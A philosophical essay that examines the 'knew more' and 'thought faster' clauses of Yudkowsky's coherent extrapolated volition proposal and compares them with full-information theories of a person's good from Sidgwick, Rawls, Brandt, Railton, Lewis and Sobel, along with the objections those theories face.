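# "Knew More" and "Thought Faster": Idealizing Knowledge and Reasoning in Extrapolated Volition

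## What "knew more" and "thought faster" mean in extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is a proposal about what goal to give an artificial intelligence powerful enough to reshape the world. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) argued that such an AI should predict what people would want if they were better informed, had thought more and had improved in certain other ways, and then act on the wishes they would then share. It should do this instead of following its programmers' moral code or people's spoken requests. The first two improvements on his list are "knew more" and "thought faster".

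Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who faces two boxes, exactly one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition is for box B. A person's volition is what he would want if his mistakes were corrected, as opposed to what he asks for or decides now.

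Yudkowsky gives four reasons why handing Fred box A, the box he asked for, doesn't help him. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it; he will predictably wish he had chosen differently; he wanted the box with the diamond and only guessed that it was box A; and he would have chosen box B if he had known the diamond was there. All four reasons apply to Fred, but some can apply without the others. If box A held a piece of glass that Fred would never be able to tell from a diamond, he would feel neither disappointment nor regret, though he still wanted a diamond and would still have chosen B had he known. The wording of CEV follows the fourth reason, what the person would choose with better knowledge, although Yudkowsky still appeals to predictable regret elsewhere in the essay.

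Fred is also an easy case because the new fact changes only his instrumental desire, meaning his desire for something as a means to something else. If we treat his wish for the diamond as intrinsic, meaning that he wants it for its own sake, then he wants box A only as a way to get it. With the new fact, he would want a different box but would still want the diamond. Most people would say "Fred wants box B" without noticing that they had extrapolated anything.

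Yudkowsky then considers a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and the question for his volition is what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. To answer it, Fred would need years of education, new skills, and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognize any of those future Freds as himself. Yet some of his current wishes are already relevant. For example, he would not want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip is.

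Yudkowsky calls the gap between the two cases distance, meaning how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the present person. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the wish looked obvious in retrospect, and at long distance he would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks human helpers should stay at short distance, because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of interfering. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision should stand. Yudkowsky allows an AI to go further, but suggests that very distant selves should have much more power to stop things than to start them.

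### The two clauses in 2004

A person's extrapolated volition is what she would want after specified changes to her knowledge, reasoning and self-knowledge, and CEV would have an AI act on the wishes that humanity's extrapolated volitions share. The formula also requires that people be "more the people we wished we were" and have "grown up farther together". The AI must act only where the results converge and the wishes cohere, and must extrapolate and interpret all this as people would wish. The word "coherent" does not mean that anyone's extrapolated volition will be coherent. GreaterWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reproduces Yudkowsky's explanation that the AI should act on the coherent parts and leave options open elsewhere.

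To explain "knew more", Yudkowsky returns to the example of the boxes. Fred says he wants box A, but if he knew the diamond was in box B, he would predictably say he wants B. Yudkowsky then imagines a Fred who refuses even to consider that the diamond might be in B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet would be indignant and bewildered to find A empty. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition "muddled", his term for wishes that contradict themselves. So even the simplest correction of a belief assumes that the person would take the new fact into account.

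The illustration of "thought faster" is a person who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With an extra week to think, she would see and prefer a simple way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. The example depends on subjective time, the amount of thinking a mind goes through. She would reach the same plan whether the week's thinking took a second or a year on an outside clock. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, summarizes CEV without the word "faster", using the phrase "had more time to deliberate" instead.

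Yudkowsky also stretches the clause by "arbitrarily" declaring that it covers thinking smarter. By this he means straightforward changes that let a person's existing mental processes use more computing power or more neurons. This is a much larger change than a free week. After a week the planner can show her earlier self the three ropes and the teddy bear, but a mind with many more neurons may reach conclusions that it could not explain to the original person. Yudkowsky concedes this and answers that such conclusions lie at a greater distance.

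The banana example, like the boxes, concerns only means, since she wants the banana both before and after the week. Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to do far more than improve plans. He hopes it will reach the moment when humanity realizes with horror that some practice it considers normal, as people who lived with slavery once considered slavery, is a crime. His half-serious candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. Such a discovery may well change what people want for its own sake. Neither the boxes nor the banana shows how more facts or more thinking would do that, and much of the later argument about the two clauses concerns this gap.

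Yudkowsky proposes to model each individual mind in detail and predict what would happen if someone reached in and upgraded it: "inserted new knowledge, had you sit down and think for a year", and watched what your opinion was after fifty years of growing up. He rejects the alternative, raised by a correspondent named Christian Rovner in the first question listed at the end of the essay, of taking the wishes of present and past humans as data and extending the trends. The AI would estimate the result of the upgrades without anyone undergoing them. Where it could not predict the result with confidence, it would say so and leave the matter open.

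He wants to set up the question so that approximating the answer is a matter of "simple fact". That is reasonable once someone has chosen the upgrades, because we can then try to predict what a given mind would say after them, however hard that is. But choosing the upgrades requires a judgment about which upgraded version of the person should speak for them. His three upgrades also differ a lot. A year of sitting and thinking is more reasoning, but fifty years of growing up would also bring new attachments, habits and losses, so it seems to belong as much to the clauses about character and company as to "thought faster".

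### How the later pages recast them

Yudkowsky restated the proposal on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists three directions in which to extrapolate an individual. The first is increased knowledge, meaning more true beliefs about "declarative facts and expected outcomes". The second is increased consideration of arguments, meaning encountering more of them and judging whether they are valid. The third is increased reflectivity, meaning greater self-knowledge and, to some degree, greater self-control.

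The knowledge clause has changed least, but its scope is now clearer. "Declarative facts" are facts that a person can state, so the definition doesn't mention experiential knowledge, or knowing what it is like to undergo something. The 2004 wording was only "more", with no upper limit given. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a companion page last updated in 2023, Yudkowsky asks what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew.

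"Thought faster" has changed a good deal. The companion page still has people thinking as fast as the AI, but adds that they would "consider all the arguments", and the list of directions mentions only the arguments. Arbital's example is now someone who wants revenge on a rival family but would be dissuaded by a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations, rather than someone finding a better route to a banana. This looks closer to the moral growth Yudkowsky wanted, though a reader could still take it as a lesson about consequences, which "knew more" would already cover.

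The new wording also adds a standard that the old one lacked. The old wording specified only more thinking, but arguments can be good or bad. Arbital therefore allows them only "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain", and distinguishes valid arguments from those that merely change minds (the page suggests that some images might change the mind of anyone who saw them). This distinction is supposed to be based on conditions that the person herself would endorse. That may be the right basis, but it means that applying the clause already requires some of her views about good reasoning.

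Reflectivity covers part of the wish to be better people. The example is a campaigner against green shoes who believes he acts from goodness of heart, but would change his mind if he saw a printout of his own emotions and found bitterness in it. Growing up together is left out, as one would expect from a list about individuals. The Arbital page also makes a more ambitious claim than Yudkowsky did in 2004. He denied then that a CEV has any moral authority, while the page presents extrapolated volition as an account of what "right" means. Among its closest antecedents, the page lists the ideal advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, in which a fully informed version of a person judges what she should want.

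### Why they come first

Another correspondent, Samantha Atkins, suggested something close to skipping these steps and asking what a wiser person would want. The suggestion was that the best vision might belong to a rare individual, and might be what most people would come to want once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky replies that the AI can only learn what "wiser" means from people's own judgment of wisdom. It cannot get the definition by consulting their wiser selves, since it would need the definition to know who those are. He illustrates this with a nonsense word, saying that you cannot ask "what definition of *flongy* you would choose if you were flongier".

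Another problem with the circular question is that too many answers would pass it. If "wiser" meant "fonder of paperclips", a person made wiser in that sense would very likely approve of the definition, so her approval would be no evidence for it.

Knowing more and thinking faster give the extrapolation a starting point. The AI first predicts what a person would call wisdom if she knew more and had thought more, and this is wisdom-1. It then models her as wiser by that standard and predicts what she would now call wisdom, which is wisdom-2. The process can repeat, moving further from the present person each time, until perhaps the definition stops changing. Each round relies only on standards supplied by earlier rounds. Yudkowsky holds that the extrapolation has to build up from the current self in this way, and cannot depend on a standard taken from the end of the process.

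The argument works only if K needs no notion of wisdom of its own. If deciding what counts as knowing more takes good judgment, then K already relies on someone's idea of wisdom, probably a programmer's. The order of evaluation is also less firm than the reply to Atkins suggests. Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky has the AI ask early on whether Fred wants a given desire to count towards his volition at all, and he would allow it to try another order if the first produced no coherent result.

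### Whether they bring people together

CEV needs people's extrapolated wishes to agree to some extent, and Yudkowsky expects both clauses to help. He writes that knowing more "increases coherence" when people disagree because they guess differently about simple questions of fact, and that thinking faster does the same when they disagree because they have solved cognitive problems poorly. He does not think the AI should be allowed to force agreement, and he accepts that humanity may turn out to want nothing in the relevant sense.

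This is plausible for disagreements that come from error, but it fails as a general rule, even in the box example. Suppose Fred and a rival each want the diamond for themselves, and Fred guesses it is in A while the rival guesses B. Each can have the box he asks for. Once they both learn that the diamond is in B, they both ask for B. Knowing more can therefore expose conflicts that mistakes were hiding, as well as remove those that mistakes created. Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how much human disagreement is of either kind.

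The point is still in dispute, and both sides are guessing about psychology. CEV now often refers to the idealized wants of a single person, without reference to AI. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, uses it this way to argue that even most people we call bad would want a world of flourishing beings if they could learn any fact and make themselves wiser. He grants that humans might diverge radically, but he doubts that many people with intact minds would hold on to false beliefs that matter for the future. He therefore expects that almost any religious zealot who knew everything would lose the wish to see sinners in hell. A commenter replied that the wish may have become part of the zealot's idea of a just world, in which case it would outlast his belief in God. The desire would have started as instrumental and become intrinsic, so correcting the belief would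 no longer remove it.

### What the clauses leave open

Yudkowsky came to think that the starting point is less simple than it looks in the boxes. On the later page, he writes that even terms like "know more" "seem complicated and value-laden". He suggests that programmers might first have to build an AI that can learn what people mean, and then teach it the terms instead of defining them formally. This is one reason he thinks CEV is not a suitable goal for the first advanced AI.

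*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) is more optimistic about this part of the proposal. It argues that any extrapolation presupposes accuracy and competence, and that people can check both today against the outside world, which they cannot do with CEV's final output. That seems right about accuracy, since anyone can open box B and look. But Fred's helper also had to choose which fact to tell him. Many things were true of the boxes, such as their weight or the grain of the wood, and Fred's desire for the diamond determined which fact mattered. When the question is what Fred should want in the first place, there is no such desire to guide the choice.

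It is unclear whether the extrapolated person should receive every fact the AI has or only those that bear on her choice, and whether her knowledge should include things she could learn only by living through them. It is also unclear how long she should think. The essay mentions a week, a year and fifty years, but gives no reason why her conclusion after one of these periods should count for more than her conclusion after another. And if the extrapolated person wants something the original person would reject, someone has to decide which of them the AI should serve.

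## Full-information theories of a person's good, and how the two clauses compare with them

Long before CEV, philosophers asked what people would want if they knew more, but they were trying to say what is good for a person. On a full-information theory, a person's good is what she would want if she were fully informed and reasoned without error. Her good here means her own well-being, which may differ from what is morally required of her.

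The theory repairs a simpler one, on which a person's good consists in getting what she wants. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) gives several reasons for starting from desire. It is hard to believe that we benefit someone by giving her things she doesn't care about and never will. Almost everyone wants friendship and knowledge, which would explain why they seem good for everyone. If someone unusual had no interest in them, it seems at least as plausible that they would not benefit her as that they would. And someone who knows pleasure well may want other things more, in which case it seems better for her to get those things, contrary to hedonism.

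But people also want things that are bad for them. Counting only intrinsic desires helps a little, since it excludes Fred's wish for box A. In a harder example from Heathwood, a man longs for a slice of cherry pie for its own sake, unaware that he has become severely allergic to cherries. The usual remedy is to ask what he would want if he knew and vividly appreciated the facts. Heathwood doubts that this example requires that remedy. Eating the slice might be good in itself for the man but bad for him overall, because the resulting illness would frustrate so many of his other desires.

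Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives a better argument for the remedy, starting from the doubts people have about their own desires. A woman who wonders whether something she wants is really part of her good usually suspects that she knows too little about it or about herself, or that a few striking features have captivated her. If she learned that, with full information and sound reasoning, she would still want herself to want it, she would presumably worry less, and if she learned that she wouldn't, she would worry more. So the theory's standard is a test that people already apply to their own wants, and it doesn't depend on anyone else's list of good things. Railton allows, however, that the adjustment of desire to belief may be "merely psychological", and that neither reason nor logic need require it.

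Full-information theories combine two ideas that the philosopher Don Loeb has argued are in tension. *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, states them as principles. According to the internalist principle, how things go for a person depends to a substantial degree on what she desires. According to the epistemic principle, it depends to a substantial degree on how well informed she is and how well she can put the information together. Taken literally, the epistemic principle implies that knowing more in itself makes a person better off. Full-information theories need only the weaker claim that informed desires are a better guide to a person's good than uninformed ones.

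### From foresight to advice

In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good on the whole is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course of action open to him. Heathwood quotes a further requirement, that the forecast be "emotional as well as intellectual", which matters because a person can know that a drink will give him a hangover without being moved by the fact. Sidgwick did not finally accept a view of this kind, but later writers built on it.

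Sidgwick's condition concerns foresight, but a person with perfect foresight could still reason badly about what she foresaw, or want several things she cannot have together. John Rawls dealt with both problems in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). For Rawls, a person's good depends on the plan of life she would choose with what he calls deliberative rationality. She would reflect carefully, imagining how each plan would play out given all the relevant facts, to find the one that best realizes her more fundamental desires. John Harsanyi's 1982 version also requires all the relevant factual information and the greatest possible care in reasoning, and adds a state of mind suited to rational choice.

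Rawls judges a person's plan by her more fundamental desires, but leaves open whether those desires deserve that authority. David Hume thought that facts could not be used to criticize them. On his view, reason cannot judge a passion that involves no false belief or useless means, even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. Richard Brandt found a way to test such desires without refuting them, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. On his account, a desire is rational if it would survive ideally vivid exposure to all relevant information that the science of the person's own time could supply. For the exposure to be vivid, MIT OpenCourseWare explains, she must be alert, have plenty of detail and not doubt the information, and she may need to go over it repeatedly.

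A woman may want a prestigious career for its own sake because her parents always praised it. No fact contradicts her wish. But it may fade after she has pictured the daily work often enough, and if it does, it was irrational all along by Brandt's test. This is one way more knowledge could change what people want for its own sake, which the examples of the boxes and the banana did not show. The lecture notes raise two doubts. First, the test stops at the science of the day, though undiscovered facts may also bear on a person's good. Second, exposure to truths may not correct desires. The second doubt is fair, because repetition might wear out a good desire, and an obsession might survive any amount of it.

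Railton removes the limit on information. He imagines giving an actual person, A, full factual information about her constitution, capacities, circumstances and history, along with "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers". She becomes A+, who knows herself and her surroundings completely and vividly and never errs in choosing means to her ends. Railton's account is distinctive because A's good depends on what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances, rather than on what A+ wants for herself.

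Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he cannot tell this from how he feels, and milk would upset his stomach further. Lonnie-Plus knows all this, as well as how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids and what will happen if the dehydration continues. He might therefore want to want clear fluids instead of milk if he were in Lonnie's place. Tad, a second traveller in the same condition, happens to want clear fluids and soon feels better. Railton uses the difference to argue that a person's real interests help to explain how his life goes, whatever he believes about them.

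We ask Lonnie-Plus for advice, rather than simply asking what he wants, partly because he and Lonnie need different things. In their comparison of these theories with CEV, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (posting as crazy88) give the example of someone who wants to go to a film. It is good for her to look up the session times, but her fully informed self already knows them and has no desire to look them up. Railton makes the same point about knowledge in general, since A+ has nothing left to learn but might well want A to learn more.

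A person and their fully informed self may also differ in taste. James Griffin observed that if he fully appreciated everything there is to want, he would want different things, such as caviar, but might get nothing out of them without the education that led him to want them. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes a similar case, in which a labourer's informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. That self's desire for a hard mathematical problem has little to do with what would make the labourer's life good. Railton's version, which philosophers call the advice model, can handle both cases, because an ideal advisor can want caviar or theorems for itself and something else for the person it advises.

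Shemmer identifies a problem with the advisor theory. An advisor has to move from what it wants for itself to what it wants for someone else, and full information isn't enough for that. If John wants his neighbour to sweep their common path more often, we learn about John's goals but nothing about the neighbour's good. An informed self who wanted leisure for himself and hard labour for his actual self would be perverse. The obvious correction, requiring the advisor to be benevolent, makes the theory circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was supposed to define. Heathwood makes the same objection.

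Shemmer suggests two milder requirements. The advisor must have good reason for its advice, and the advice must be justifiable in principle to someone the actual person could reasonably trust, even if she could not follow the justification herself. Without that, he thinks, advice turns into imposition. He also argues that even the best reading of Railton does not match our ordinary idea of well-being.

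### David Lewis and imaginative acquaintance

A+ is an enormous idealization, and Railton wondered in a footnote whether the description of her condition settles what she would want. David Lewis's theory requires much less idealization. He presented it at a symposium published as *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989) and gave its general form again in the reprint, *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999). On this theory, values are exactly those things that we would tend to value under ideal conditions. To value a thing is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. A person therefore need not know every fact about the world, but she has to imagine this one thing as thoroughly as anyone could and then see whether she wants to want it.

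Requiring a second-order desire excludes cravings, since an addict who imagines his drug perfectly may desire it and wish that he didn't. The requirement works less well for some other desires. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, objects that a person may care about having very clean and neat surroundings and yet doubt that this has much value. Lewis could reply that such a person doesn't want to have the desire, but she may be content to have it. His theory is also broader than Railton's. Michael Smith notes in his symposium paper that Lewis is analysing value in general, while Railton's A+ was meant to settle only what is good for A. Lewis's theory is also stated in terms of what "we" are disposed to value, so it has to specify whose dispositions count. Lewis admitted some discomfort about this, because his theory comes close to implying that different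 things would have been values if people had been differently disposed.

Loeb argues that a theory can satisfy either of his two principles but not both. Brandt stays close to the person by asking how she would respond to information she could take in, but this leaves out facts that matter to her good and that she could not absorb. Railton includes all the facts, but the desires that count then belong to someone else, whom the MIT notes call Super Sally. Basing a person's good on her desires was appealing partly because it explained why she is moved to pursue it, and she may not be moved by Super Sally's desires. Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995, which Norlin (1995) reviewed.

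Railton's argument from doubt is a partial answer. People do care what they would want for themselves if they understood their situation better, so the advice matters to them to some extent before they follow it. How much it matters must depend on how different the advisor has become from the person advised. Lonnie would listen to someone who knew about dehydration, but it is much less clear that he would listen to a being with unlimited powers of thought who recommended a life he found repellent. Yudkowsky's notion of distance measures this difference, and his preference for short distances whenever human helpers are in charge is in effect a preference for Loeb's internalist principle. CEV lets the AI extrapolate further, so the advice is better informed but loses some of its connection to what the person cares about now.

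### A definition and a procedure

Muehlhauser and Williamson think the main difference between CEV and these theories is their purpose. The philosophers want to define what it means for something to be good for a person, so their account must give a plausible answer in every case, and a single clear counterexample may refute it. CEV is supposed to help an AI find out what people value, accurately enough to produce what Yudkowsky calls a "Nice Place to Live". Such a method can fail in odd cases and still be worth using, much as a thermometer can be useful without defining heat.

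Yudkowsky replied under the post with a story about chess. A philosophy undergraduate advises a programmer to have her program make good moves. She asks what a good move is, and he tells her that it is wise, highly informed, and will not later turn out to have been bad. This doesn't help her write the program. She needs a test that a computer can apply to a board to tell whether it is a win, and a way of searching through possible moves. With unlimited computing power, such a program would play perfect chess, so she can start work on approximating it with the power she has. Yudkowsky likewise wants a specification of benevolence that a machine could compute in principle and approximate in practice.

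He thinks Railton's kind of theory is attractive because it seems to describe steps that a machine could take with a model of a person's decisions: adding true knowledge, running the process for longer and giving it more knowledge of itself. The first two steps amount to "knew more" and "thought faster". He doesn't think they are enough, because an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, and he doubts that correcting its beliefs and running it forward would turn it into a coherent set of goals.

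The chess story shows why a vague ideal is no use to a programmer, but the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the rules of chess settle what counts as winning and the search only has to find a way to win. In extrapolation, more knowledge and longer thought correspond to the search, so something else has to correspond to the rules and determine which results are correct. If the correct result is whatever the procedure would yield with unlimited computing power, then CEV defines its target after all, and a counterexample to the definition is a counterexample to CEV. If the target is independent of the procedure, we need a reason to expect the procedure to come near it. Yudkowsky seems to accept that the target is independent when he writes that he wants something "close enough to a correct core metaethical structure" to cover what people want, ought to want or might regret asking for.

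Muehlhauser and Williamson's defence therefore works for the 2004 version of CEV, for which Yudkowsky claimed no moral authority, but not for Arbital's later account, which defines "right" as extrapolated volition.

Railton is also closer to the practical side than the contrast suggests. He thinks clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. Lonnie-Plus recommends them because he knows those facts. Railton compares this with radioactive decay, where an expert assigns a probability of one fifth because that is the objective chance. The informed self is then something like a measuring instrument. Railton notes that giving someone the information may disturb the desires we hoped to measure, so we need a "perturbation theory" to allow for the interference. He adds that if we had a general theory of how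 desires vary with beliefs, we could work out a person's interests from facts about her and drop the imaginary A+. An AI that predicted a volition from a model of the person would be doing much the same.

### More knowledge, more thought and other people's wishes

CEV's "knew more" clause requires more knowledge, while Railton's theory requires full knowledge. The clause is therefore easier to satisfy, and it may avoid David Sobel and Rosati's objection that nobody could be fully informed because having some experiences rules out having others. But full information has the advantage of a definite stopping point. Two people who each know "more" may know different things, and their wishes may differ for that reason alone. Yudkowsky later suggests that people should know what the AI knows, a limit that resembles Brandt's, with the AI's knowledge in place of current science. This would be an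 odd definition of someone's good, since her good would change whenever the AI learned something, but it is a sensible enough procedure because nobody can consult unknown facts.

The order of learning matters here too. Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish an idealized agent, described only by its features, from an extrapolated one, which results from changes to a particular person. CEV uses extrapolation. Railton describes A+ by her features, but he supports his belief that there is a definite answer about her by imagining a series of small changes. We have a fair idea how Lonnie's desires would change if he learned what milk does to him, and perhaps we could reach A+ by many steps of that size. Railton says this works only if the order of the steps makes no difference in the end, and he calls that a big "if". The same condition applies to "knew more", but if different orders led to different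 wishes, CEV's AI could leave the matter open. A theory of the good would still have to say what is good for the person, or that several things are equally good for them.

On reasoning, however, CEV requires more than the full-information theories do. Railton's A+ reasons without error, but he requires only that she be instrumentally rational, choosing efficient means to her ends. Any change in those ends comes from seeing and imagining the facts fully. Yudkowsky expects much more from "thought faster", including moral discoveries comparable to the recognition that slavery was a crime. Rawls and Harsanyi come closer to this by requiring careful reflection, but on Rawls's account the reflection serves desires that the person already has. Railton, Rawls and Harsanyi can treat the thinking as finished without saying how long it should take, while an AI that simulates a week or fifty years of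 it has to stop at some point.

CEV also includes wishes of every kind, whereas Railton's account of non-moral good covers only what is good for the person herself. Derek Parfit gives the example of a woman who meets a seriously ill stranger once and hopes he will recover. Years later he does, but she never hears of it. Her desire has been fulfilled, yet it seems wrong to say that her life has gone better. This is a problem for desire theories of well-being, but CEV should count her wish whether or not its fulfillment benefits her.

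Cruel desires, by contrast, are a more serious problem for CEV than for a theory of well-being. Railton admits that some people may be so made that they have interests in things the rest of us find repulsive. He can accept this because calling something good for a person doesn't commit him to calling it morally good, and he can still condemn it on moral grounds. Heathwood points out that there is no obvious reason why vivid information should always extinguish a desire to torture kittens. If such a desire survived extrapolation in CEV, it would be dangerous, because the AI may act on extrapolated wishes and the proposal includes no separate moral theory to overrule them. CEV has to rely on the cruel wish failing to cohere with other people's wishes, or on the clauses about character.

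### Living a life and predicting it

Most of the philosophers want the informed person to know what alternatives would be like. Sidgwick asks for a forecast of the person's feelings, Rawls for a review of what it would be like to carry out each plan, and Lewis for imaginative acquaintance with the alternatives. Shemmer argues that to choose between two films, a person needs to know how each would affect her. By the same reasoning, to choose between lives, she would need to have experienced all the lives open to her, so the advisor would have to be someone who had lived a great many lives.

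Yudkowsky wants to avoid this by prediction. The AI would have a model of how the person decides and, on the simplest version, would replace the false beliefs in it with its own true ones. It could then predict how she would react to a life without anyone having to live it. He is also wary of letting experience settle what is good for a person. A version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, and he doesn't want that opinion to count in his extrapolated volition as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather judge the future experience, including the new desires that would come with it, by his present values. This would exclude the addict's enthusiasm, but it may also exclude what the labourer would learn from mathematics, since the labourer's present values may give theorems little weight. Yudkowsky concedes that he has no good solution to one part of the problem,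 which is that a model detailed enough to judge conscious experiences correctly might itself be conscious.

CEV's wording raises a further difficulty, because "our wish if we knew more" refers to what the informed people would wish, which is the version that Railton abandoned. People who already knew everything relevant might not want schools or libraries, and might prefer entertainment that nobody now alive could follow. Yudkowsky's later remarks bring CEV closer to the advice model. The corrected volition would receive an accurate model of the original person, so that it could predict her experiences and not assume that she would react as it does. That should solve the caviar problem, but it doesn't supply Shemmer's missing standard, since a malicious advisor could use an accurate model as well as a kind advisor could.

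CEV does somewhat better here because it is a procedure. A definition of a person's good would be circular if it used the idea of benevolence, but a machine could use that idea to find out what is good for someone without circularity. But programmers would then have to build benevolence into the machine, which CEV was meant to save them from doing directly.

### Which objections carry over

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, challenges the theory with a case about ends. Lonnie's case, like Fred's, concerns only means, since Lonnie wants to feel better throughout. Zhuang's traveller David is also miserable abroad, but there is a music festival near his apartment, and we are to suppose that music would be good for him for its own sake. If outsiders cannot work out that a fully informed David would advise him to go, Zhuang argues, his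 good rests on an unexplained personal desire and the account becomes circular. If they can work it out from what David already likes, his good depends on his present state of mind, and Railton wanted it to be more independent of that. If they work it out from tastes he would acquire with full information, the advice may mean nothing to David as he is now, with no feeling for music.

The charge of circularity is not convincing, because facts about David could settle what he would want even if no outsider knew them. The last alternative is more serious, and it changes when we move to CEV. Zhuang asks whether an informed self's preference gives the actual David any reason to go. An AI acting on his extrapolated volition could arrange a world with more music in it without persuading him of anything. David's indifference would then be an objection to what the AI was doing rather than to a theory.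 David Enoch asks why anyone who bases a person's good on her desires should idealize them at all. This question is easier to answer for CEV, since better information is obviously useful in a method for finding something out.

Muehlhauser and Williamson examine four objections from Sobel and conclude that their force depends on how the extrapolation works. One objection is that a person has many informed selves, at different times, who may disagree. They think this is as much a problem for CEV as for Railton's theory, and they suggest a parliament, an idea they take from Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate versions of the person extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and have some of them vote and trade. A vote among hypothetical selves would look arbitrary as a definition of the person's good, but the result seems worth having as evidence about it. Muehlhauser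 and Williamson say they would feel better informed about their own values if they knew how their own parliaments had voted. Yudkowsky agrees that the parliament is the best available model, and thinks only hardware limits the number of voices.

Two more of Sobel's objections concern a single advisor who lives through one life after another, with amnesia in between. They don't apply to a parliament, which needs no such advisor. But no member of the parliament has experienced all the lives being compared, so each may misjudge the ones it hasn't led. That possibility might be enough to defeat a definition of a person's good, but how much it matters for CEV depends on how large the errors are, which nobody has estimated.

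The last objection is that an informed self might look down on the actual person's life and think her better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that this objection probably still stands, and a parliament doesn't obviously help, since all its members might share the contempt. Yudkowsky answers that the informed self would judge this way because it measures the actual life as a loss from its own level. He says this habit of human psychology already produces inconsistent choices, and the extrapolation would have to remove it anyway. If he is right, the corrected volition would see improvements to the person's life as gains for her. But removing the habit is a further change to how she evaluates things, and neither more knowledge nor more time to think guarantees it.

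## Objections to the fully informed self

Full-information theories assume that someone could know everything relevant about the lives open to her and still have a view about which is best for her. In the 1990s several philosophers denied this. Their objections mostly concerned one part of full information, knowing what a life would be like to live.

Sobel (2009) explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization* why a theory based on desire cannot easily give that part up. Suppose a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. In a sense she wants the marriage she imagines and not the one she would get. For her desire to respond to the real marriage, she needs an accurate forecast of how it would feel as well as what would happen in it. Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers make sure the taster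 is equally hungry for each flavour, have her clear her palate in between, and vary the order, so that each spoonful gives her an accurate idea of that flavour. They can do this without any opinion of their own about which is best.

Sobel adds that an idealization that cannot supply this forecast loses its best justification. Fifteen years earlier, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) had argued that nobody could have such a forecast for all her possible lives, and he called the approach "unworkable". One of his examples was a first kiss. Nobody can find out what each of her possible first kisses would be like by having them all, because only one of them can be her first.

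Sobel argued in 1994 that the informed self must either learn about a life without living it or live it, and that both options have problems.

### Learning about a life from reports

Suppose Ana could become a concert pianist or take over her parents' farm. She could read everything written about both lives, question pianists and farmers, and study a forecast of her own days in each. Sobel holds that some experiences carry information that no report contains, so only someone who has had them can judge a life built around them. If Ana has never been absorbed in music, she can know that pianists call that absorption the best thing in their lives without knowing how much it would matter to her.

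In a 2006 doctoral thesis, Anton Tupa replied that knowing what something is like is not evaluative in any important sense, and that a judge could assess a life from facts that can be stated. This seems too quick if desire is the standard. An experience can change what a person wants, whether or not it is itself a kind of evaluation, and a full-information theory relies only on what the informed person wants.

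Yudkowsky's reply is better. His AI could predict what Ana would want after twenty years at the piano, even if no description could convey those years to her now. It would then judge the predicted life by her present values, for the same reason as in his heroin example. The extrapolated self may know how strongly an addict craves heroin, but the craving should not become an equally strong reason to supply it. He calls that transfer "direct empathy" with a future self.

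The example shows that having lived a life doesn't make someone a good judge of it, but not that a person can judge well without having lived it. The pianist's love of music and the addict's love of heroin both come from experience, and both seem excellent to the person who has them. Ana can reject heroin using her present values, because she already cares about the health and friendships she would lose, but those values may be as little help to her in judging music as the labourer's are to him in judging theorems. Yudkowsky admits that the problem is difficult, and that his approach moves the difficulty into constructing a volition that cares about future selves in the right way. Prediction can therefore provide the information without anyone living the life, but someone must still decide how much the predicted enthusiasm should count.

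### Living one life after another

If reports are not enough, the informed self has to live the lives. On the serial model, she lives them in turn and remembers them all. Ana spends forty years as a pianist, then starts again as a young woman on the farm. But her memories of those forty years make her a different farmer from the one she would have been. The quiet may feel like a rest or like exile, and either way she doesn't learn how it would feel if she had never left. She will probably also act differently, perhaps turning down the neighbour she would otherwise have married, and then she isn't living the life she was supposed to judge. Holding her to the original choices and feelings would fix this only by preventing her memories from influencing her.

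In the ice cream test, drinking water between flavours keeps one from affecting the taste of the next. The amnesia model applies the same remedy to lives. Ana forgets each life before the next begins, so her earlier lives don't affect how she experiences the farm. But this leaves a separate judge for each life, with an outlook formed by that life. The pianist thinks the farm would have stifled her, while the farmer is glad she never left.

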